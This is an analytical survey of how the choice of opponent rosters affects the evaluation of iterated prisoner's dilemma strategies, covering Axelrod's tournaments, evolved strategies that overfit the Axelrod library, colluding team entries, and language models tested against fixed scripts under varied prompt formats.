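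In the 272-player field, trained strategies took most of the top places, and the average cooperation rate was 63 per cent. The leaders cooperated with one another but appeared to exploit weaker players. Harper and colleagues had already found that Tit for Tat won none of 50,000 repeats of a tournament with 176 library strategies. Borufsen's k42r did better than Tit for Tat in most of these fields, perhaps because its extra rules had little use when nearly everyone cooperated. An evaluator using only the 1980 field would have had little reason to prefer k42r.

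### Five opponents that predict the overall score

Robert Axelrod also looked for a small group of opponents that could represent the whole field. He used linear regression to predict an entry's average score over all 63 opponents from a weighted sum of its scores against five of them. The re-run gives similar weights.

| Opponent | Weight reported in 1980 | Weight in re-run |
|---|---|---|
| k60r (S6) | 0.202 | 0.232 |
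| k91r | 0.198 | 0.188 |
| k40r (Ruler) | 0.110 | 0.072 |
| k76r (Tester) | 0.072 | 0.064 |
| k67r (Tranquilizer) | 0.086 | 0.114 |
| Constant | 0.795 | 0.791 |

An entry that earns 3 points a round against each of the five has a predicted average of 2.80 with either set of weights. R², the share of the differences in average score that the prediction accounts for, was 0.979 in the original analysis and 0.957 in the re-run. Knight and colleagues tried different numbers of predictors and found little improvement beyond five.

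The weights suggest that many opponents in the roster were redundant. Each opponent contributes only 1/63 (about 0.016) of an entry's average, but k60r has a weight of 0.202 in the original regression. An entry that scored one point more per round against k60r therefore tended to average about 0.2 points more overall, roughly what one would expect if a dozen other opponents had responded in the same way. A large roster may give an evaluator much less independent information than the number of opponents suggests.

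This result doesn't justify dropping the other 58 entries. The regression was fitted to Robert Axelrod's 63 entries, and a different kind of agent might not fit it. A developer who knew the five could also overfit an agent to them. Even for the original entries, an R² of 0.957 leaves typical errors about a fifth as large as the spread of scores. That is accurate enough to tell strong entries from weak ones, but probably not Tit for Tat from k42r, which were 0.017 points apart.

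### Nash averaging and its costs

An evaluator can keep the whole roster and change the weights instead of choosing a few representative opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which sets the weights automatically. For agents that play one another, it converts each agent's chance p of beating each opponent to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which are positive when the agent usually wins. It then looks for a weighted mixture of agents that no other mixture beats on average. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against that mixture.

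In their example, three agents form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each win has log-odds of 4.6, or a probability of about 99 per cent. A plain average rates all three at 0. If the evaluator adds a copy of C, B's average rises to 1.15, because the opponent it beats now counts twice, and A's falls to −1.15. Nash averaging gives A and B a weight of 1/3 each and the two copies of C 1/6 each, so all the ratings stay at 0.

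An evaluator would use the version of Balduzzi and colleagues' method for agents and tasks, with each script as a task, because the prisoner's dilemma isn't a contest with a winner and a loser. When tasks have different scoring systems, Balduzzi and colleagues rescale each task's scores to run from 0 to 1.

In the ten-round example where adding Grim trigger changed the winner, the focal agents were Tit for Tat and Always Defect. After rescaling, Always Defect scores 1 and Tit for Tat scores 0 against the Always Cooperate and Always Defect scripts. Against the Tit for Tat script, the scores are reversed. Nash averaging gives the Tit for Tat script a weight of 1/2 and the other two scripts 1/4 each. When the evaluator adds Grim trigger, Grim trigger and the Tit for Tat script split the 1/2 weight, and both focal agents are still rated 0.5.

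The extra script no longer reverses the ranking, but the method can no longer distinguish the two agents. Rescaling also hides the size of the differences, so a lead of 50 points to 30 counts the same as 10 to 9. Without rescaling, the imaginary player choosing tasks puts all the weight on the Always Defect script, because both focal agents score least there. The Always Defect agent then wins 10 points to 9, and the scripts that reward cooperation have no effect on the result. Neither version helps much in finding out which agent cooperates well.

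Balduzzi and colleagues also acknowledge that the weights can jump after a tiny change in the data. In another of their three-agent examples, the weights go from 1/2, 0 and 1/2 to 1, 0 and 0, and the second agent's rating drops from 0 to −1.5. An evaluator with noisy match results would need to check whether more repetitions changed the weights.

The method can still expose an unbalanced set of tests. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published results for 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari video games, and the human tied for first place. They concluded that the programs of the time had seemed better than people because the set had too many games that suited the programs. Reweighting could reveal this only because the set also had games on which the human did well. It could not have made up for missing games, just as it cannot make up for co-players missing from a roster.

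### What the surviving code can settle

Attempts to rebuild the first tournament show why it matters to have the second tournament's code. The library's developers had to write the first tournament's programs from Robert Axelrod's descriptions, some of which are vague. In *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament*, Knight (2019) ran the rebuilt programs 500 times, and Tit for Tat came eighth of 15 on the combined results. The top eight had similar scores, and the winner can change with the random seed. In Axelrod-Python's *Running Axelrod’s First Tournament*, three seeds produce three different winners, including Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat's original win may have been luck, or the new programs may differ from the old ones. Because the original code is lost, we cannot tell which.

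In the second tournament's code, a reader can find the line that fixes Champion's count, remove it and see what changes. Axelrod-Python's *axelrod fortran* package lets anyone run a match between two of the original entries by giving their code names, so other researchers can use the same opponents without rewriting them.

Even with their original code, the tournament entries are not necessarily a good sample of possible partners. Over 200 rounds, a strategy without randomness needs a move for each of about 10¹²⁰ possible histories, so there are about 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰ such strategies. No tournament could cover more than a tiny fraction of them, and an evaluator needs only the partners that an agent is likely to meet. The 1980 entrants were volunteers who had read why Tit for Tat won the first tournament. Repeating their tournament 25,000 times gives a much better estimate of which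 strategies win against those entries, but an agent that will meet less cooperative partners, or make occasional mistakes, needs to be tested against a different set of opponents.

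## Strategies trained to beat the library

Entrants to Robert Axelrod's second tournament submitted their programs without seeing the other entries. Users of the Axelrod Python library can read every opponent's code in advance, and can have a computer try thousands of strategies against those opponents and keep the best. Harper and colleagues did this for their 2017 paper, and without noise, their trained strategies outscored all the human designs they tested.

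### Evolving strategies against known opponents

Harper and colleagues took several general forms of strategy and searched for the settings that earned the most points. One form was the lookup table, and another was the finite state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state and the opponent's last move determine its next move and next state. A hidden Markov model is similar, but its next move and next state are random, with set probabilities. The researchers also trained lookup tables that contain probabilities instead of fixed moves, and small neural networks.

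For most of these forms they used an evolutionary algorithm with 40 candidates. Each candidate played every training opponent many times. The ten best survived, and the program filled the other 30 places with altered copies and combinations of existing candidates. By default, the mutation rate was 10 per cent and the search lasted 500 generations, so a full run tried about 15,000 candidates.

They then entered the trained strategies in a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds a match, and repeated it 50,000 times. They did the same with 5 per cent noise. The table shows seven of the strategies, with their points per round and rank in each tournament. The last column gives their rank in Knight and colleagues' 272-strategy tournament.

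| Strategy | Origin | No noise | 5% noise | Rank among 272 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 (lookup table) | Trained | 2.955 (1st) | below 15th | 1st |
| Evolved HMM 5 (hidden Markov model) | Trained | 2.954 (2nd) | 2.392 (6th) | 2nd |
| Evolved FSM 16 (state machine) | Trained | 2.952 (3rd) | 2.375 (10th) | 6th |
| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (state machine) | Trained with noise | 2.919 (5th) | 2.515 (3rd) | 7th |
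| Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 (neural network) | Trained with noise | 2.864 (11th) | 2.534 (2nd) | below 16th |
| DBS | Human design | 2.857 (12th) | 2.573 (1st) | 15th |
| Omega Tit for Tat | Human design | 2.841 (15th) | 2.387 (8th) | 3rd |

Without noise, trained strategies took the top 11 places. The best human design was DBS (Desired Belief Strategy), which analyses its opponent during the match and adjusts its play. Its designers built it for noisy games. With 5 per cent noise it came first in at least three-quarters of the tournaments, but with its default settings it doesn't win at 1 per cent noise.

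The trained strategies cooperated with other strong players and retaliated quickly against those that defected. They did not get their high scores by beating their opponents. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 outscored its opponent in only about 48 of its 175 matches, while Always Defect did so in about 162 but ranked far from the top on points.

Vincent and Fryer (2021), in *Top Score in Axelrod Tournament*, show how much training against the library can improve a strategy's rank. They wrote a ten-state machine by hand, guided by the average cooperation rates of the library's top 80 players, and it came 35th of about 220. After 50 generations of evolution against the library, a revised version came fourth. A further 500 generations produced an eight-state machine that came first, scoring 2.888 points a round, while EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 scored 2.878. They used the same library for training and for the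 final ranking.

Two of the eight states were unreachable, so Vincent and Fryer removed them and ran the tournament again. The six-state machine makes the same moves as the eight-state one, but this time it scored 2.878 and led by only 0.002. The change between the two runs was as large as the original lead, so more repetitions might have put another strategy first.

### How much of the lead is overfitting

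The trained strategies are to some extent tuned to the roster. Harper and colleagues trained them against opponents from the library, and the tournament's 176 players came from a later version of it. Training for most of the trained strategies did not include DBS and several other newcomers, but it did include many of the rest. Harper and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. A person who wrote a strategy for an earlier tournament had no chance to try 15,000 versions of it against this pool, so comparing the trained strategies with human designs partly measures how much preparation each had.

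Later results suggest that the strategies also learned something more general. In the 272-strategy field, trained strategies took 11 of the top 13 places, even though that field included the 63 programs from 1980. But their lead over the best human design fell from 0.098 points a round to 0.016. Omega Tit for Tat, which adds rules to Tit for Tat for escaping alternating defections and giving up on opponents that seem random, rose from 12th to third when Knight and colleagues added the 1980 programs to the library. This may be because many of those programs resemble Tit for Tat. The extra opponents did not help human designs in general, since DBS fell from 11th to 15th.

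The 272-strategy field was not a held-out test, because about 77 per cent of the players came from the library. At least three of the 1980 programs weren't new to the library either, since the 2017 tournament already had Python versions of Tit for Tat, Tester and Graham Eatherley's entry.

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random from the library, ran four types of tournament with them, and repeated this about 11,400 times. In the standard tournaments, which had a fixed length and no noise, Harper and colleagues had trained ten of the 15 strategies with the best median ranks. The best of them, Evolved HMM 5, typically finished in the top 1 per cent of the field. Glynatsi and colleagues had expected this because of how the strategies were trained, but still found it noteworthy because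 the rosters were random.

Drawing random rosters shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular set of weights, but every opponent still comes from the library, so the result can't be used to predict how the strategies would do against unfamiliar opponents.

The trained strategies are most clearly overfitted to the playing conditions. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, which won without noise, missed the top 15 with noise in both studies. Harper and colleagues think that a table based on the last two rounds does badly with noise because accidental defections get mixed up with deliberate tests, apologies and retaliation. In Glynatsi and colleagues' 117 tournaments with both noise and random endings, only one strategy from the 2017 training made the top 15, and it had been trained with noise. The evidence suggests that the strategies are more specialised to long matches without errors than to the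 quirks of individual opponents, but nobody has separately measured how specialised they are to those opponents.

### What a clean test would need

For a clean test, the evaluator would first need to set some opponents aside before training, keeping similar strategies in the same set. If the library's ten majority-rule strategies were split between the training and test sets, a candidate could train against one and then be tested against a near-copy. The meta strategies cause a similar problem because they rely on other strategies to choose their moves.

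The researchers would then finish training and choose their entries before running any held-out match. They would keep the match length and noise the same as in training, so that any drop in score came from the new opponents. The main result would be the average score against the held-out opponents alone, reported with the scores of human designs against the same opponents.

Nobody appears to have published such a test for the library's trained strategies. Knight and colleagues have already run most of the matches for an approximate one, since their large tournament paired every trained strategy with every 1980 program. Someone could average the trained strategies' scores against just the 1980 programs, leaving out those that were already in the library. Someone could also use the public training code to evolve new strategies on half the library and test them on the other half.

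The closest attempt uses a different trained strategy. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 49 learning agents against one another and against seven scripts, including Tit for Tat, Win-Stay Lose-Shift and a version of Grim trigger. This produced a strategy they call memory-two bilateral reciprocity (MTBR). It usually copies its opponent's last move, but it cooperates after two rounds of mutual defection and forgives its opponent's first-round defection if it cooperated in that round itself.

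Su and colleagues then tested MTBR against scripts outside the original seven. These included eight zero-determinant strategies, which force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run scores, and more than 10,000 randomly chosen memory-one strategies. MTBR did well, even though its training had used different payoffs. However, the main test pools still contained the seven training scripts, so the averages mix familiar and unfamiliar opponents. Many of the tests also measured how well MTBR spreads through an evolving population rather than how many points it earns from a new partner.

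MTBR's rule also reflects the lack of an unconditional defector among the seven scripts it trained against. Most of those scripts can return to cooperation if their partner does, so cooperating after two rounds of mutual defection often raises MTBR's score. Against Always Defect, MTBR would cooperate every third round for the whole match and average about 0.67 points a round, while Tit for Tat would average almost 1.

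### A roster that makes a selfish agent cooperate

The best strategies in the 2017 tournament never defected first, although Harper and colleagues had trained them only to maximise their own points. The strategies learned to cooperate because it earned them more points. Harper and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because several of the training opponents retaliate harshly. When they trained a fixed lookup table that used only the previous round, the result was Grim trigger.

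EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 may be less cooperative than its opening suggests. In a sample tournament that Glynatsi and colleagues report, it cooperated only about 84 per cent of the time after a round of mutual cooperation. If it never defects first, its defections after such rounds must have come against opponents that had already defected. It seems to exploit some opponents that defect and then go back to cooperating.

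In a ten-round game, for example, the roster can determine whether a selfish agent cooperates. Suppose the roster gives equal weight to Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Grim trigger, and the agent knows this but not which one it is facing. It can cooperate throughout and earn 30 points against any of the three, or defect once to find out how its partner reacts.

If the agent defects in round 1, it cooperates in round 2 and looks at its partner's move. A partner that cooperates must be Always Cooperate, so the agent defects for the remaining eight rounds. If the partner defects, the agent cooperates again in round 3. Tit for Tat cooperates in that round, and the agent cooperates with it to the end. Grim trigger defects again, so the agent defects for the last seven rounds.

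| Co-player | Cooperate throughout | Defect once, then adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 30 | 48 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 29 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 12 |
| **Mean over all three** | **30** | **29.67** |
| **Mean without Grim trigger** | **30** | **38.5** |

With all three scripts in the roster, the agent scores slightly higher by cooperating throughout. Without Grim trigger, it averages 8.5 points more by defecting first than by cooperating. If Grim trigger has weight g and the other two scripts split the rest evenly, defecting first averages 38.5 − 26.5g points, which is better than cooperating when g is below about 0.32.

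An evaluator who looked only at the matches with Always Cooperate would see the agent cooperate in all ten rounds on one roster and in one round on the other. The agent has the same motives and partner in both cases. It looks kind on the first roster because it can't rule out Grim trigger without taking a risk.

Of all the plans open to the agent, the best one against the three-script roster also cooperates for nine rounds. An agent that first defects in round k can earn at most 3(k − 1) + 5(11 − k) points from Always Cooperate and 3(k − 1) + 5 + (10 − k) from Grim trigger. These add up to 64 for every k, because defecting one round earlier gains 2 points against Always Cooperate and loses 2 against Grim trigger. Tit for Tat yields at most 32 points, and only if the first defection comes in round 10. The highest possible mean is therefore 32, which the agent gets by cooperating until the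 last round and then defecting.

A high cooperation rate on this roster is therefore weak evidence that an agent cares about its partner's payoff. An evaluator could learn more by telling the agent which script it is facing. An agent that cooperates for ten rounds with a partner it knows to be Always Cooperate gives up 20 points, and it can't be doing so to avoid retaliation.

### Players that recognise one another

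The defection in round 1 helps the agent work out which script it is facing. Players can also agree in advance on opening moves that identify them to one another. In 2004, researchers held a tournament to mark the 20th anniversary of Robert Axelrod's work. According to Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2006), the organisers changed the rules by adding noise and letting each researcher enter more than one player, which led several researchers to enter teams.

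A team from the University of Southampton won an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with entries that worked together. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains that these entries began each match with a pre-arranged sequence of moves to recognise one another. *TFT KO'd by TSG in IPD* (2004), a forum discussion from the time, reports that when two of them met, one sacrificed its own score so that the other could win repeatedly. When one met an outsider, it defected to keep the outsider's score down. Southampton's entries took the top three places, while those that had sacrificed their scores finished at the bottom.

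A simple calculation shows why this works. Suppose that a tenth of the players are helpers and that everyone else plays Tit for Tat, including the team's leader when it meets outsiders. If we ignore noise and the opening moves, the leader gets 5 points a round from helpers and 3 from outsiders, an average of 3.2. The helpers defect against outsiders, so an outsider gets 1 point a round from them and 3 from everyone else, an average of 2.8. The leader wins because its researchers also entered the helpers, and it would have no advantage if entered alone.

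Noise makes recognition harder. With 5 per cent noise, a ten-move opening contains no errors only about 60 per cent of the time, so a team needs to allow for mistakes. Team member Nick Jennings said in the University of Southampton's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* that the team had found a way for agents to recognise and collude with one another despite the noise.

Some people thought this was unfair. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), an earlier version of Glynatsi and colleagues' paper, quotes the objection that the game assumes the two prisoners can't communicate. The Southampton players had no separate channel for messages, but they signaled to each other through their moves. A contributor to the 2004 forum discussion suggested responding with a program that imitates one of Southampton's leaders. If it learned the opening sequence,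 it could collect the helpers' points.

Training can produce this kind of recognition without anyone designing it. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) evolved state machines to take over a population that began as half copies of the candidate machine and half copies of an opponent. At each step, one player was copied, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaced a random player. A candidate therefore benefits from cooperating with its own copies and keeping the opponents' scores low.

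Two of the three trained machines developed a recognition sequence. TF1 cooperates twice, defects once, and then cooperates with any opponent that has made the same three moves, until that opponent defects. Of the other strategies in the study, only Prober 4 established cooperation with TF1 after a different opening, and it took about 20 rounds. The third machine, trained with 1 per cent noise, developed no such sequence.

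In a 200-round match with a copy of itself, TF1 cooperates in every round except the third and averages 2.99 points per round. An evaluator who tested it only in self-play could hardly distinguish it from a strategy that always cooperates. The evaluator would have to pair it with an unrelated partner to discover how rarely it cooperates with other strategies.

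## Language models playing against fixed scripts

Evolved and hand-written strategies exist only to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. A language model can play it too, given written rules. Before each round, the evaluator's program sends the model a prompt with the payoffs and the moves so far, asks for a choice and extracts it from the reply. The script receives that choice like any other player's move. Nobody can determine a model's rule by inspecting its billions of parameters, so researchers try to infer it from how the model responds to partners whose rules they know.

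### Thirteen scripts and 25 models

Affonso ran the broadest of these studies, testing 25 models from seven developers on 38 games at a cost of about $1,950. Ten of the games measure cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three games about paying into a common fund, and three others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models faced 13 scripts, including the five standard ones and Random. The rest are mostly variants, such as a Tit for Tat that forgives one defection in ten and another that opens with a defection.

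The roster has some of the faults of a plain list of strategies. One script, Mirror, duplicates Tit for Tat. Two others reward defection because they do the opposite of the other player's last move. One of these, Reverse Tit for Tat, opens with a defection. Over ten rounds against it, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 points and one that always defects earns 46, so a low cooperation rate against such a script is good play.

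To keep the names of the moves from influencing the models, Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" in each match with one of six pairs of letters, such as J and F, and varied the order of the two options at random. The prompt gave the full history and the total number of rounds, usually ten.

Sixteen of the models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, played against the scripts, one another and copies of themselves, with five matches for each combination of game and partner. The nine frontier models, which cost far more to run, played only against scripts, with one match for each combination.

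Affonso summarises each model's behaviour with two conditional cooperation rates: how often it cooperates after its partner cooperated in the previous round, and how often it cooperates after its partner defected. Tit for Tat would score 100 and 0 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 came close, with 92.8 and 4.5 per cent. GPT-5 Nano scored 2.1 and 1.0 per cent, so it defected almost regardless of what its partner did. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected (22.2 per cent) than after its partner cooperated (14.3 per cent), which a partner could exploit by defecting.

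### How the roster changes a cooperation rate

These two rates show how far a model's overall cooperation rate depends on its partners. Let p be the model's cooperation rate after cooperation, q its rate after defection, and x the share of rounds in which its partners cooperate. After the first round, the model's expected cooperation rate is

m = p·x + q·(1 − x).

Against a roster that cooperates 90 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate at a rate of 0.928 × 0.9 + 0.045 × 0.1, or about 84 per cent. Against a roster that cooperates 30 per cent of the time, its rate would be about 31 per cent. The model follows the same rule in both cases, but an evaluator using the first roster would call it highly cooperative, while an evaluator using the second would call it mostly selfish.

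The next table applies the formula to six of Affonso's models. The last two columns are calculations, and the others come from his results.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Partners' cooperation in the study | Reported rate | With 90% roster | With 30% roster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% | 71.5% | 84% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 62% | 56.8% | 75% | 25% |
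| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 56% | 50.3% | 62% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% | 39.8% | 62% | 24% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 37% | 19.9% | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 31% | 1.5% | 2% | 1% |

GPT-4o Mini overtakes Claude Opus 4.6 against the uncooperative roster. It does so whenever partners cooperate less than about 35 per cent of the time, because it forgives more defections.

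The formula also closely reproduces the 71.5 per cent cooperation rate that Affonso reports for Claude Opus 4.6. Partners had cooperated just before 469 of the 648 moves he counted, which gives an expected rate of 68.4 per cent. Adding the first round, in which the model always cooperated, raises it to 71.6 per cent.

Affonso observes that Anthropic's frontier models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than its cheaper Haiku models, and suggests that the company's training makes more capable models more cooperative. But the frontier models played only scripts, while Haiku also played other models, several of which hardly ever cooperated. In rounds after the first, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 31 points more than Claude Haiku 4.5. By the formula, the gap would be 12 points if both had faced the mix of partner moves that Haiku faced, and 17 points with the mix that Opus faced, so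 roughly half of the difference remains.

Even this correction is rough, because a partner's moves depend partly on the model. Tit for Tat cooperates more with a cooperative model, so some of the 72 per cent in the table results from Opus's own moves. Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Random don't have this problem, because their moves don't depend on the model's. An evaluator could report the results from those three separately.

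Affonso's comparison across generations is more reliable. GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano were tested with the same design, and their cooperation rates differ greatly whatever the mix of partners. But he exaggerates the practical effect when he warns that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The 33-fold change is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini's 50.3 per cent to GPT-5 Nano's 1.5 per cent. GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3 per cent of the time, so its defection rate is a little less than double GPT-4o Mini's.

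### What the pooled rates leave out

Affonso pools each conditional rate over all ten cooperation games and all partners, which can hide the rule a model follows. Suppose an agent forgives its partner's first defection in a match and no later ones. In ten rounds with Always Defect, it cooperates after one of the nine defections it can respond to. With the Tit for Tat variant that opens with a defection, it forgives that defection, and both cooperate from then on. The agent's rate of cooperation after a defection is 11 per cent with Always Defect, 100 per cent with the Tit for Tat variant and 20 per cent overall. The pooled rate mostly reflects play against Always Defect, which supplies nine of the ten defections counted.

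The two rates also don't distinguish Tit for Tat from Grim trigger. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and likens them to Grim trigger because they cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time after a defection, but Tit for Tat would also produce a low rate after defection. Grim trigger's permanent retaliation would instead lower the rate after cooperation. GPT-4.1 cooperated 72.2 per cent of the time after cooperation and 1.5 per cent after a defection, which also meets Affonso's thresholds for a grudge-holder, but his table lists it as a strict reciprocator.

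Pooling can even give a wrong forecast. If two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 both opened with cooperation and then followed the pooled rates, their cooperation would fall to 59 per cent by round 10 and average 76 per cent. But Affonso notes that in the standard prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's frontier models cooperated in every round with Always Cooperate. Two copies that open with cooperation face the same history that Always Cooperate would produce, so they should also cooperate throughout, unless the prompt includes more information about their partner.

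The frontier results also rest on few matches. The design gave all nine frontier models the same list of opponents, but Affonso has between 56 and 90 cooperation matches for each, so their actual rosters can't have been identical. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 63.8 to 79.3 per cent, wide enough to include the estimates for the three other frontier Claude models. Each model played each script only once in each game, so an unusual result could be a quirk of one conversation.

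The prompt states the number of rounds, so a model can work out that a defection in the last round will go unpunished. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1 per cent in round 9 to zero in round 10, and GPT-4.1's fell from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at about 56 per cent. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperates for what it can gain later. He concedes that the Claude models may instead have failed to consider that the match was ending. Telling the model which script it faces, and that the round is the last, could help to show which explanation is right.

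### A roster of 240 strategies

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, used a much larger roster of 240 classical strategies. Matches lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, and the researchers repeated each pairing 20 times. Their prompt named the game and asked the model to choose between cooperating and defecting. They tried several wordings first and kept the one with the most consistent results, so the published scores don't show how much the wording mattered.

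Singh and colleagues conclude that language models did at least as well as the best classical strategies, and that the models rarely defected first, punished defections and were generous. Their evidence includes the number of matches the models won, a measure that would have ranked Tit for Tat last in Robert Axelrod's first tournament. They also use the Axelrod library's moral ratings, including Eigenjesus and Eigenmoses.

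In the study's more unusual test, the partner switches from one script to another in the middle of a match to see how players adapt. Scripts suit this test because the evaluator knows the exact round of the change. Ten people played under the same conditions, but Singh and colleagues contradict themselves about who adapted faster. In the abstract, they say the models rival or surpass people, but in the introduction they list as a contribution the finding that models adapt worse than people. In their results table, the best model recovers 3.7 rounds after the switch, while people take 5.4. They also write that people cooperated more after the switch, but the table gives cooperation rates of 62.3 per cent for people and 66.8 per cent for the model.

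The payoffs in that table are also a problem. The study uses the standard payoffs, so a player that cooperates in a fraction c of rounds can average at most 3c + 5(1 − c), or 5 − 2c, per round.

| Player and partner | Cooperation rate | Reported payoff per round | Highest possible at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, fixed script | 78.5% | 4.12 | 3.43 |
| People, script that switches | 62.3% | 3.76 | 3.75 |
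| People, AI model | 69.1% | 3.95 | 3.62 |
| AI model, fixed script | 81.4% | 4.25 | 3.37 |
| AI model, script that switches | 66.8% | 4.01 | 3.66 |

Four of the five payoffs are well above the maximum, and the fifth would require a partner that cooperated in every round. A model that averaged 4.25 could have cooperated in at most 37.5 per cent of rounds. According to the caption, the cooperation rate covers only the rounds after the switch, so the payoffs may cover more of the match. That can't explain the rows with a fixed script, which had no switch. Until somebody reconciles the figures, the comparison between people and models doesn't support a conclusion either way.

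### Holding the scripts fixed and changing the prompt

A script responds only to moves, but a model also responds to the wording of its instructions. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. Four models played ten-round matches against Tit for Tat, Random, Always Cooperate and Always Defect, and against copies of themselves, with 30 runs for each condition. The prompts gave the model the persona of a strategic player that maximises its long-term payoff and looks for exploitable patterns in its opponent. The researchers wrote three versions of the persona with almost the same content, as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table.

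The next table shows how many percentage points the cooperation rate moved when only the format changed. The figures for scripts are averages of the absolute change across the four scripts.

| Model | Paragraph to list, with scripts | Paragraph to list, with a copy | Paragraph to table, with scripts | Paragraph to table, with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
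| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

In the same game, two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when they had the paragraph and 23.0 per cent when they had the list.

Changing how the game was described had smaller effects. The researchers described the same payoffs in neutral terms, in moral terms (cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player) and in terms of risk. Cooperation with scripts differed between descriptions by at most 24.3 points for GPT-5.2, 11.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.7 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also presented the history of moves as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. This changed cooperation with scripts by at most 11.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by about 5 points or less for the other three models.

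In the same group's earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more from Always Cooperate with the table persona than with the paragraph persona. That is the full difference in payoff between always defecting and always cooperating against that script, so the model defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph. An evaluator who tried only one format would have concluded either that GPT-5.2 always cooperates with a harmless partner or that it always exploits one.

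Few of the differences between models in Affonso's study are that large. He gave his models no persona and planned to test other framings but did not do so at scale, so his data can't show whether his rankings are stable. An evaluator who wants to describe a model's disposition needs to test several equivalent prompts and should report the spread of results. Scripts make the extra runs easier because the partner requires almost no computation.

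Small choices in the evaluator's program, such as how it handles invalid replies, can also affect the results. When Ye and colleagues could not extract a valid choice from a reply, they counted it as a defection, while Affonso excluded such matches. A model that often garbled its answers would therefore look selfish in the first study but would only have some of its matches excluded from the second.

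### Whether play with scripts predicts play with other models

The persona experiment is the most direct evidence here on whether tests with scripts predict how models play with their copies, and the results are discouraging. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, switching from the paragraph to the table had the largest effect of any format change when the partner was a script and the smallest when it was a copy. With the table, GPT-5.2 defected against Always Cooperate but cooperated with its copy about 97 per cent of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the format hardly mattered in tests with scripts but changed cooperation between copies by about 36 percentage points.

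Some of this gap may come from the prompts, because the experiment changed the description of the partner along with the partner itself. A model playing a script was told that its opponent followed a fixed, unknown policy, while a model playing a copy of itself was told that the other player was another model with the same prompt framing. A model instructed to look for exploitable patterns has more reason to exploit a fixed policy than to attack a player that probably reasons as it does.

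A better design would vary the partner and its description independently. Some models would play a script and be told it is a script, while others would play a script and be told it is a model. The same two descriptions would be used for partners that are real models. If the description caused most of the gap, scripts would be much better predictors when the prompt didn't say what the partner was. As with Always Cooperate and a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, the focal model cannot distinguish two partners while they make the same moves and the prompt describes them in the same way, so its play should diverge only after their moves do.

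The averages are not quite comparable either. Almost any competent player will tend to defect against Always Defect, so changing the format has little effect there, and including that script lowers the average change across the four. Results for each script would show whether play against one of them, perhaps Tit for Tat, predicts play between copies better than the four together do.

Affonso's data could provide more evidence, because his 16 cheaper models played both scripts and one another, and anyone can download the results. He finds that most models cooperate with copies of themselves at least about as much as with other models. Researchers could use the same games to check whether the models rank the same against the 13 scripts as against the 15 other models.

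In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pair six models with one another instead of with scripts, in four games including the prisoner's dilemma. They argue that an evaluator can measure an agent's performance in these games only relative to a population of other agents. They report the average payoff when all six models are equally common, then run a simulation in which models that earn more become more common and score each model against the resulting population.

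A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. In repeated games, the average score was 0.59 with the equal mix and 0.99 after the simulation had adjusted the population, because the remaining models cooperated with one another. Rankings can also change. In a game about contributing to a common fund, where players could also sign contracts, Qwen3-30B ranked second in the equal mix and second to last after the simulation.

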